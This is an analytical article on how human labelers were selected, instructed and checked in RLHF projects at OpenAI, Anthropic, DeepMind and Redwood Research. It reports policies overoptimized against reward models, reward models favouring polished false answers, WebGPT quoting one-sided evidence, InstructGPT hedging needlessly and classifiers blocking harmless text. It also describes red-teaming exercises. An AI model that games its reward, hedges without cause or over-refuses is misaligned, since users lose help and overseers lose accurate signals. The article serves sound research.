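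The reward model was more biased toward longer summaries than people were. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. The larger reward model did so for 82.8% of all edits, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Better agreement between researchers and labelers would not have fixed this, since the labelers the model learned from were less biased than the model.

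Careful labeling also did not prevent the policy from being overtrained against the reward model. As researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. One heavily optimized policy summarized a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

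The LessWrong post *on learning to summarize*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, raised a concern familiar from 2019, that the people who evaluated the summaries seemed to be the same people who had supplied the training labels. This is less worrying than it was then, because the labelers closely matched the researchers, who would have made similar choices. The problem remains, though, because both groups might overvalue the same thing.

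### How much of the improvement came from the labeling

The team behind the 2020 models changed many other things at the same time as its treatment of labelers, so those changes may also explain the models' success, which people often cite as evidence for treating labelers well.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | original GPT-2 in the main runs | models already trained on human-written summaries |
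| Labels for Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64,832 |
| Choice | best of four | better of two |
| Collection | during training, with 19 updates to the reward model | in batches, with four main rounds of reward models |
| Supervision of labelers | by Scale AI | by the researchers |

The researchers also removed very short human-written summaries from the data and used separate networks for two parts of the reinforcement learning algorithm that had shared one, which worked better in a direct test. The number of labels, at least, barely changed, so it is unlikely to explain the overall improvement.

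Even the size of the improvement is hard to state. Labelers preferred the main 2019 model to human-written Reddit summaries 96% of the time, compared with about 70% for the best 2020 model. These percentages are little help in judging which model was better, because the 2019 researchers distrusted their labelers' verdict and the 2020 team used stricter labelers and better human-written summaries.

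The rise in researcher–labeler agreement is the result most directly attributable to the labeling operation. Agreement depends partly on which summaries people compare, but a larger language model does not make labelers read more carefully. The team did not vary the individual measures, so there is no way to tell whether the hourly pay, the training, the notes or the conversations contributed most to the rise.

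Each doubling of the reward model's size also raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points, more than doubling the number of labels did. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters takes about three doublings, which would add 5 to 6 points if the trend held over that range. Getting the same gain from more labels would take roughly 30 times as many. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the 2020 work, also found that gains grew with model size. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, though the judge was GPT-3.5 rather than people.

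A larger reward model only predicts labelers' choices more accurately. In 2019, labelers liked copied sentences, and the policy had already learned that preference. A larger model trained on the same choices might have learned to copy more reliably. Better labels were therefore probably necessary for summaries that the researchers themselves considered good, even if size accounts for much of the models' skill in writing them.

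Some of the difference in copying would have appeared without any change to the labeling, which weakens this argument. In 2019, GPT-2 copied little from Reddit posts when the team first trained it on human-written summaries, and all of the 2020 policies started with the same kind of training.

The effect of collecting comparisons in batches is the least certain, because the team did not also test online collection. The researchers also chose which models' summaries to compare as they went. By the paper's counts, fewer than a quarter of the comparisons used to train the final reward models included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

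Two peer reviewers questioned what *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) said about collecting feedback, according to the reviews published with the paper by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One asked whether anyone had tested the claim that offline feedback was better than online. The other wanted a comparison with the 2019 work and objected that a "high-touch relationship with labelers" was not a good contribution, but later raised the paper's score from 2 to 6. A third reviewer praised the thought that had gone into training the labelers. The meta-review, which summarizes the reviewers' opinions, attributed the strong results to the scale of the data and models.

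Readers of *on learning to summarize* also disagreed. One thought the gains came mainly from better labels and a larger model. Another had tried the 2019 method on music written out as text. It worked badly even though he had rated the samples himself, so the labels matched what he wanted. He suspected that the small reward model needed too many examples to learn his taste, and that larger models learned more from each one. This is one person's experience with a different task, but it suggests that good labels were not enough for a model of that size.

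The team could have separated these explanations by training the same 2020 models on two sets of labels, one from closely supervised labelers and one from labelers working under the 2019 arrangement, but it did not run that experiment. The most defensible reading is that the new operation brought the labels much closer to the researchers' judgments and that this improved the summaries, though nobody has measured by how much.

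### What it cost

Collecting the training data took "thousands of labeler hours", plus "significant researcher time" to keep the quality high. Stiennon and colleagues gave no more exact figures. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, each comparison took two to nine minutes of paid time on average. Labelers in the 2017 project needed only three to five seconds to choose between two clips. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model also took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

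Nostalgebraist pointed out that people experienced in data labeling already knew the value of clear guidelines and close contact with labelers. Other teams used anonymous crowdsourcing sites because they lacked the time or money to do better. On this view, OpenAI had the resources to do what many teams would have liked to do.

The expense also limited what the researchers could learn. They could show that their policies beat models trained on summaries that Reddit users had written, including a model ten times larger, but they couldn't show that choosing between summaries was the best use of their labelers' time. To test that fairly, they would have had to pay labelers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, then train a model to imitate those summaries. They decided that this would cost too much.

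## Screening tests and changing instructions in InstructGPT and WebGPT

The summarization labelers judged only summaries, and the researchers had told them what made a summary good. OpenAI's next two projects required much broader judgments. For InstructGPT, labelers judged how well a model carried out whatever a customer had typed, such as a request for a story about a frog or a question about computer code. For WebGPT, they judged paragraph-length answers to questions on subjects they often knew little about.

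InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Labelers wrote example answers for the first stage of training, then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 46% of these prompts asked the model to write something, 11% asked for ideas, and only 4% asked for a summary. Labelers had to infer what each customer wanted without knowing how the text would be used. The researchers told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and generally to skip it if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

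### Choosing about 40 labelers

The InstructGPT team hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI. Some prompts were toxic, sexual, violent or political, and the researchers wanted labelers who would notice this and respond sensibly. They selected candidates on four criteria:

1. **Flagging sensitive content.** Candidates marked which prompts and outputs could provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had labeled the same set and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
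2. **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
3. **Writing answers.** Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. **Knowing different groups.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so the researchers used these answers to put together a team that covered a broad range.

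The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on sensitive content, 75% agreement on rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Because the fourth criterion had no right answer, the researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results. They did not publish how many people applied or how many questions each test contained.

The cutoff for rankings looks strict, because researchers who judged summaries in 2020 agreed with each other only 73% of the time. A member of the research team could have failed the test unless its outputs were easier to tell apart than those summaries.

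Three of the four criteria concerned sensitive content, but labelers later marked only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive. The test therefore mostly measured a skill that little of the work required, rather than general judgment. This was reasonable if mistakes on sensitive prompts would do the most harm.

Selecting labelers by agreement also affects what gets labeled harmful. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the people with the most inconsistent answers from two sets of human feedback, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of labelers can therefore decide the verdict, though the reversals don't show which verdict was right. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that their labelers did not represent everyone the model would affect. They suggested that when a text mainly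 affects a minority group, labelers from that group should perhaps count for more.

### Why one ranking is not 36 separate labels

The researchers showed labelers four to nine outputs at once to collect more data from each reading of a prompt. Labelers scored each output from 1 to 7, answered some yes/no questions about it, then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed.

Ranking K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

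Many of these comparisons are redundant. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, it follows that A ranks above C. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking without ties contains about as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes/no answers, or half of what 36 separate judgments could provide. A single misunderstanding of the prompt could also lead a labeler to get many of the 36 comparisons wrong.

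At first the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. Each output then came up in as many as eight separate training steps, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the particular examples too closely and predicted new choices badly. The researchers fixed this by training on all the comparisons from one prompt together. The loss for a prompt x became

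loss(x) = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The sum runs over every pair of outputs, where y_w is the one the labeler ranked higher and y_l is the one ranked lower. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine outputs from counting more than a prompt with four. The reward model also had to process each output only once per prompt, which saved computation. The researchers reported that the model predicted choices outside its training data much better, though they did not say by how much.

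### Instructions that reversed between training and evaluation

While collecting the training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

The researchers trained on a different priority because a model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and they had not decided which ones. Toxic text might be useful to someone building a filter for it, for example, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests too. They left these decisions for later work.

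InstructGPT learned to put helpfulness to the user first, as labelers had in training. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. They considered this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the model's greatest limitation. Stricter screening of labelers would not have helped, because a labeler who followed the training instructions perfectly would have rewarded the same behavior.

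Under the evaluation instructions, labelers were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless output when the priorities conflicted. They could choose the other output if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the task was not high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

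Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time. Many of these evaluations came from people who had also produced the training data, and who now had to reverse the priorities they had followed then. The InstructGPT paper does not report any check of how fully they did so.

Early in the project, labelers marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because labelers had to speculate about how someone would use the text. The prompts gave little indication, since they came from a web page where customers tried out the models. The researchers replaced the question with more concrete yes/no questions about whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, encouraged violence or self-harm, gave harmful advice or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

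Most of these questions are easier to answer, although "harmful advice" still requires some guessing about consequences. But many of the things they asked about rarely came up in customers' prompts, so the researchers could not find statistically significant differences between models on them. They did find differences on more common faults. In tasks where the output should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

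The researchers revised the instructions during the project whenever labelers found them confusing or the researchers better understood what they wanted to measure, so labels from different months followed somewhat different rules. OpenAI later published some guidance of this kind in its *Model Spec* (2024), which sets out objectives for its models and how to handle conflicts between those objectives. The company intended it as guidelines for researchers and labelers, and based parts of it on documents it had already used for RLHF.

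### Whether labelers taught the model to hedge

InstructGPT sometimes avoided answering simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that "there is no way to accurately predict" the result, then listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that this happened partly because they had instructed labelers to reward outputs that acknowledged uncertainty. Labelers may then have favored outputs that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to score those outputs higher.

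The researchers did not test this. They chose the pumpkin example to illustrate the problem and gave no figures on how often the model hedged. The evaluation instructions excerpted in the paper even discourage one kind of hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the false premise rather than answer that the matter is unclear.

Later evidence suggests that labelers don't normally reward hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four sets of comparisons, including those from WebGPT and the 2020 summarization project. Expressions of uncertainty such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference. A reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant trained on these datasets magnified the difference, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03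 and uncertain ones −1.86.

If labelers slightly dislike hedging when they have no instructions about it, it would take something like an instruction to make them reward it, which fits the researchers' suspicion. But *Relying on the Unreliable* counted short phrases, a different kind of hedging from InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin, which was noncommittal for a whole paragraph. To settle the question, the InstructGPT team would have had to collect labels on the same outputs with and without the line about humility in the instructions.

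More recent reward models also tend to penalize uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer opened with such a phrase, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A team that wants a model to admit uncertainty therefore probably has to ask labelers to reward it, and then check that they do so only where the uncertainty is justified.

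### Labelers who skipped the screening test

The InstructGPT team also hired a second group of labelers from the same companies without giving them a screening test. These held-out labelers evaluated the finished models but produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened labelers.

The gap of nearly five points does not show that the test was useless or even harmful. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the two groups may not have been judging equally difficult outputs. The held-out labelers compared finished models, some of which were much better than others. If the figure for screened labelers includes the training data, many of their comparisons were between outputs from similar models, which are harder to rank. The researchers did not say which comparisons they used for either figure.

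The test measured agreement with the researchers and skill with sensitive content, and was not designed to find people who would agree with each other. The paper does not report how the held-out labelers did on either measure. Labelers may agree with each other because they share a shortcut, as some probably did in 2019. Few prompts were sensitive, so a group could also handle those badly and still have a high overall agreement rate.

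The result suggests that people from these companies could rank ordinary outputs consistently without passing the test. To find out what the test added, the researchers would have needed to give both groups the same comparisons and measure how often each group agreed with the research team, counting sensitive prompts separately.

The held-out labelers were more useful for checking whether InstructGPT merely suited the people who had trained it, a doubt that also applied to the 2019 and 2020 results. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labelers did. In another check, the researchers split the screened labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. Guessing would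 have been right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for new labelers. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the screened labelers, including any mistakes those labelers shared.

### Judging WebGPT's answers by their sources

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that searches the web through a text-only browser, copies passages from the pages it finds, and writes an answer that cites them. Most of its questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Few labelers knew enough to judge whether an answer was true, and researching it themselves would have been slow and subjective.

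Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, therefore asked labelers the easier question of whether each claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still check whether a quoted passage supports the sentence that cites it.

The labeler read the first answer, rated how trustworthy its sources were, and marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. The labeler did the same for the second answer, then compared the two on several points and gave an overall rating. Unsupported information counted most against an answer, followed by failure to address the main question. A comparison took about ten minutes, so the project's 21,548 comparisons represent roughly 3,600 hours of work. To save time, the researchers made everything except the overall rating optional in 90% of cases for most of the project.

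Nakano and colleagues used only the overall rating for training, and merged "better" with "much better". The marks WebGPT's labelers made on individual claims resemble the descriptions of faults that the 2019 team had suggested collecting. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of this extra information, but this did not significantly improve its predictions of the overall ratings. The steps may still have made labelers read more carefully before choosing.

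The team hired 10 people through Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, and paid them by the hour. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Candidates did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every labeler. In surveys, they asked labelers what shortcuts they had found.

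Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures count a comparison as half an agreement when only one person called a tie. These rates are close to those for summaries in 2020, although the WebGPT task was much harder and the 2020 team left ties out. Nakano and colleagues credited quoted sources with improving agreement, but they gave no agreement rate for answers without sources, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

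Detailed instructions also had a drawback, since ordinary readers may judge answers by different criteria. To compare WebGPT's answers with the top-voted answers on Reddit, the team removed the citations and hired new labelers, who received only brief instructions and had to check facts with a search engine. These labelers preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The researchers put more trust in a comparison with answers that their own labelers had written using the same browser, because both sets of answers had sources and the researchers knew which criteria the labelers were applying. In that comparison, labelers preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time.

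Extra labels improved WebGPT's reward model more than they had improved the 2020 summarization model. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the model's size raised it by only about 0.4%, though the trend for size was noisy. Size had helped more in the summarization work. WebGPT's reward models learned from only about 16,000 comparisons, a quarter as many as the summarization models, so extra labels may have helped more simply because labels were scarcer.

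A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. In one example the researchers picked to show a failure, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and told a user that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Labelers also found it hard to spot subtle errors in how an answer paraphrased its sources.

Nakano and colleagues worried more that their method rewarded a model for finding passages that would convince labelers, even if most of the evidence pointed the other way. Labelers saw only the passages the model quoted, much as the evaluators of OpenAI's robot hand saw it from only one angle. WebGPT already tended to accept a question's assumptions, and the researchers expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. They suggested training models to look for evidence both for and against a claim, so that labelers would see what a one-sided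 answer had left out.

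## How Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research ran their labelers

OpenAI judged its labelers largely by how often they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic instead wanted labelers to use their own sense of what was helpful or harmful. DeepMind split good behavior into separate rules and asked labelers about particular ones. Redwood Research asked labelers only whether someone in a story got hurt, but needed the answer to be right almost every time.

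### Anthropic relied on labelers' own judgment

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant on conversations between labelers and earlier versions of the assistant. The labeler typed a request, read two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

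The researchers collected two kinds of comparisons. For helpfulness, labelers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to get a model to behave badly, which is called red teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The project produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, in total two and a half times as many as OpenAI had collected for summaries.

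Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and the rest from Upwork. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers accepted only people in the US who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They had also tried the general and international pools, where spot checks suggested the work was considerably worse, but they did not study this systematically.

About 20 people were producing about 80% of Anthropic's data, so instead of testing everyone who signed up, the researchers read those people's conversations and kept working with the ones whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They suspected that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also be better judges of its responses, and writing was easier to check than judgment. The group later grew to about 30 regular labelers, roughly half of them from Upwork.

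Anthropic's researchers talked to this group every day on Slack, where they announced tasks and discussed difficult cases. Anthropic paid Upwork labelers by the hour, which made it easier to encourage careful conversations. It paid Mechanical Turk labelers by the task, which gave them a reason to hurry. The Mechanical Turk labelers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week.

Bai and colleagues wrote that they mostly let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. But the instructions for helpfulness included a page of advice and worked examples. The assistant was supposed to help as a friend or an expert would. If someone asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta and the model answered $317, labelers were never to reward the answer, because the model had no way to get the actual price. They were also supposed to check specific factual claims and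 be very suspicious of web links.

Labelers often preferred responses with broken links. The researchers had not expected them to check many facts, but noted that a broken link is probably one of the easiest lies to catch. Checking a link takes time, and most of the comparisons came from people who were not paid extra to do it.

### Why Anthropic accepted 63% agreement

When the researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the labelers about 63% of the time. That is 26% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with 46% for OpenAI's summaries. Bai and colleagues called the result poor but suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the rest of the test data.

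The researchers had also tried to measure quality by asking labelers to review each other's choices, because benchmark questions are hard to use when every labeler is having a different conversation. Labelers who discussed difficult subjects often got lower scores, since the two responses were harder to tell apart and the models kept changing. A manager who relied on these scores might have dropped the people who asked the most demanding questions.

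The researchers also considered judging people by how well they reviewed others' work, but those scores did not match the researchers' own impressions of who wrote good conversations. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture that good writers make good judges, because the review scores were unreliable.

Anthropic accepted the labels partly because Bai and colleagues hoped that, for the same money, varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

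Their results support this to some extent. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, as one would expect if many of the labelers' mistakes were scattered and partly canceled out. It also chose the better response 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons Anthropic wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group reported an average human score of 75% on the same set.

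The reward model's three most confident mistakes on that test all concerned honesty. In the worst one, someone asked how US presidential elections work. One response admitted that it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other was a polished explanation that wrongly put the total number of electors at 270, and the reward model scored it much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, and the reward model may have misjudged it because it was unlike the text in the training data. But labelers who rarely check facts would also train a reward model to score polished, false answers too highly.

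The crowd was also small. If about 20 people supply most of the data, one person's habits can affect thousands of comparisons. Daily conversation on Slack makes their judgments less independent. Bai and colleagues did not report how much the labelers differed from one another.

The most practical problem the researchers reported was that labelers in the red-teaming task always chose the worse response, so each conversation moved further toward bad behavior. This was useful for finding failures but probably less useful for teaching the model how to respond well to a hostile user. The researchers believed this design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other teams to have labelers choose the better response.

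### Judging harm without a definition

A second Anthropic paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), describes the company's red teaming in more detail. The researchers collected 38,961 conversations from 324 people in the US, all but 17 of them from Mechanical Turk. They asked labelers to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" but did not define "harmful", which they considered too complex and subjective. After each conversation, labelers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

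About 50 people produced around 80% of the red-teaming conversations, an average of over 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. Mechanical Turk labelers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so working fast paid well, and some of them reused one sentence with a few words changed. Repetition like this is hard to catch with an agreement rate, because each conversation may be labeled correctly and still add almost nothing new. Ganguli and colleagues repeated their main analysis with adjustments for the most prolific and most effective people, and the results barely changed. But that analysis compared how well different models resisted red teaming, and a dataset can be good enough for that comparison and still cover few kinds of harm.

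To find out whether people agreed on what counted as success, the researchers had three other labelers review each of 1,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.32 among the three reviewers and the person who had held the conversation. The standard version of kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing as much as a 0 and a 4, which makes agreement on a five-point scale look worse than it is. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the person who had held the conversation, who may have judged the result differently from people who only read it.

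Even an agreement score of 0.55 allows for plenty of disagreement, and the researchers described agreement overall as poor to fair. Some of the disagreement is presumably about values, such as whether a crude joke is harmful. Other judgments require knowledge. For example, only someone who knows chemistry can tell whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous chemical would work. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their labelers had such expertise. They suggested letting labelers mark the conversations that needed an expert, and asking specialist organizations to test the models. Anthropic soon moved away from human judgments of harm. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human labels for helpfulness but an AI model's labels for harmlessness.

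### DeepMind divided good behavior into 23 rules

DeepMind built a chat assistant called Sparrow that could search the web and show labelers the evidence for its answers. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and divided these goals into 23 rules in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. The rules ranged from broad ones, such as staying on topic, to narrow ones, such as "Do not offer financial advice", which had a note that general questions about investment were fine. The researchers based the rules about harm on published research on harmful language, and consulted a lawyer at the company about legal, medical and financial advice.

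DeepMind kept each of Sparrow's rules short enough for labelers to understand without reading the others. In one task, a labeler saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, then rated the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". In another, labelers chose the best of several responses without being asked about the rules. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgment and combined the models' scores.

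DeepMind's labelers lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. Before starting, they did 5 to 10 practice tasks written by the researchers, and after each one they saw the correct answer and the reason for it. They also answered test questions that should have been easy for anyone who understood the task. For rating rules and choosing responses, the researchers used data only from people who got at least 75% of these right. OpenAI had also used a 75% cutoff for InstructGPT, but it applied to agreement with researchers on real judgments, which left less room for honest disagreement.

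Labelers still disagreed often. When they chose the best of three responses, they agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties. Glaese and colleagues considered this fairly low, but guessing would give 33%, so 67% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. By that measure, they agreed slightly more than OpenAI's labelers did on summaries.

#### Asking about specific rules or about harm in general

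DeepMind tested its approach more directly than Anthropic had. Labelers held 1,078 conversations with an early version of the assistant. In about half of the conversations, the researchers asked labelers to make the assistant break one specific rule. In the rest, the target was a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific harm rules listed as examples. Other labelers then checked every conversation against all the rules, including the general one. Two people rated each conversation on each rule, and nobody rated more than five rules per conversation.

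The researchers also used the conversations about specific rules to train two models to predict whether any rule had been broken. One considered each rule separately and the other made a single overall judgment. The table compares their results.

| | Specific rules | General harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between labelers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Model trained on all the data | 0.85 | 0.77 |
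| Model trained on half the data | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Each score in the last two rows is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen conversation that broke a rule than to a randomly chosen one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. The model that considered each rule separately did better with half the data than the other model with all of it. This matters when collecting more data exposes more people to unpleasant text.

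The agreement figures come from the same conversations, and their margins of error do not overlap. They are some of the best evidence that narrower questions make labels more consistent. But each person rated at most five rules, so a verdict on whether any specific rule was broken combined several people's answers, while a verdict on general harm needed only one person's. The comparison therefore doesn't show exactly how much one labeler's consistency improves. Subtle rules also helped less, and agreement about microaggressions was low.

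The comparison between the two models provides less evidence about labelers, because both models learned from answers about specific rules and the researchers also built them in different ways. The result suggests that keeping rules separate during training is useful, but it does not show what would have happened if labelers had answered only the general question.

#### How rules changed the data that DeepMind collected

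Giving labelers specific rules gave DeepMind more control over what they looked for. Labelers given a specific rule were more likely to find a violation of it than those looking for harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few labelers seemed to think of as harmful even though it was on the list in front of them. A team that lacks examples of one problem can therefore ask labelers for them directly.

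DeepMind also limited how much upsetting material labelers saw by setting strict initial limits on data about sensitive rules and letting labelers skip tasks without penalty. As a result, it collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions but only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression. Training reduced violations of most rules, but not of those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues thought the smaller amount of data was one reason for these exceptions.

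They also suspected that people choosing the best response had sometimes rewarded responses that broke the rules without realizing it, since many of them had never done the rule-labeling task. The reward for following the rules would then have had to counteract the reward for popular responses.

A list of rules can only cover harms that somebody has thought of. When labelers looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained something harmful that no specific rule covered, mostly a few kinds of misinformation and dangerous information. Rules for individual responses also miss problems that only appear across many responses. Sparrow might never say that women make bad scientists, for example, yet rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists.

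Even the researchers sometimes found the rules hard to apply. In one conversation, a user who wanted a boyfriend said he should be kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love and was "clearly not a male". One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, but another pointed out that it had not. A third then noticed that the reply might imply Sparrow had a gender of its own, which a labeler working alone would probably have missed. They concluded that Sparrow had not broken the first rule they considered but might have broken another.

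### Redwood Research needed labels with almost no errors

Redwood Research wanted to know whether training could make an AI system reliable enough for situations where a single failure would be catastrophic. The team chose injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to block the new sentence if it introduced an injury.

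Daniel Ziegler, first author on OpenAI's 2019 paper on training GPT-2 with human labels, led the project. He had moved to Redwood after working on OpenAI's alignment team, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The new task avoided much of the ambiguity of the earlier one, because labelers only had to decide whether someone got hurt, which non-experts can usually recognize, rather than which of two texts was better.

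Labelers needed detailed instructions even for a simple question. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) told them to follow the most natural reading of the text. A new injury to a living person or animal counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. News that an existing injury was worse than it had seemed also counted, as did illness and death. The injury had to have started by the end of the new sentence. A shared document covered further cases.

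The researchers hired over 100 people through Upwork, Surge AI and a Facebook post, though 25 of them supplied more than 95% of the labels. Recruits first had to match the researchers' answers on ten passages. The researchers later audited some of the labelers' work. They also hid the source of each passage so that it would not influence the labelers' answers.

#### What happened to doubtful cases

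Labelers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the researchers counted "Unsure" as an injury when training the classifier. If several people labeled a passage and disagreed, the researchers used an answer from Redwood's staff if there was one. Otherwise, they used the most common answer, or the more cautious one if there was a tie.

The classifiers were so cautious that they blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the language model could write replacements. Labelers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The same caution might work less well for an assistant, where blocking a quarter of the harmless answers could leave many people without help.

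For the main test, the researchers collected 100,033 new passages and had two people label each one, with a more trusted labeler settling disagreements. The "Unsure" option was missing because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labels. To keep the tests consistent, the researchers also removed it from their other test, which used passages that labelers had written to fool the classifier. Many borderline passages in that test ended up counting as injuries, and the two labelers disagreed on 10.2% of all its passages.

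On the 100,033 ordinary passages, they disagreed 391 times, or 0.39%. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because only 2.4% of the passages contained an injury. Two people who each picked 2.4% of the passages at random would agree 95% of the time. The number of disagreements was equal to 16% of the number of injuries.

#### Why a few wrong labels mattered

Because the classifier failed so rarely, a few labeling errors could distort the result. Redwood tested four versions, and each missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. About 97,600 other passages contained no injury. If the labeling process had wrongly marked one in 50,000 of these as injuries, the test would have included about two false injuries. A classifier that correctly let both through would appear to have missed two injuries, as many as the best versions actually missed.

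The mistakes Ziegler and colleagues reported show that this was a real concern. Between them, the four versions missed four different passages. The researchers considered only one clearly an injury, because it implied that a character named Alex had died. In another, a character tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met. Logan was probably hurt or ill, but he could have been drunk. The final version missed this passage and one other borderline case, so it had between zero and two failures, depending on how one reads them.

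Wrong labels can also hide failures. If both labelers and the classifier miss an injury, the test counts the passage as a success. Someone has to reread the passages to find these errors, because no analysis of the classifier's scores will reveal them.

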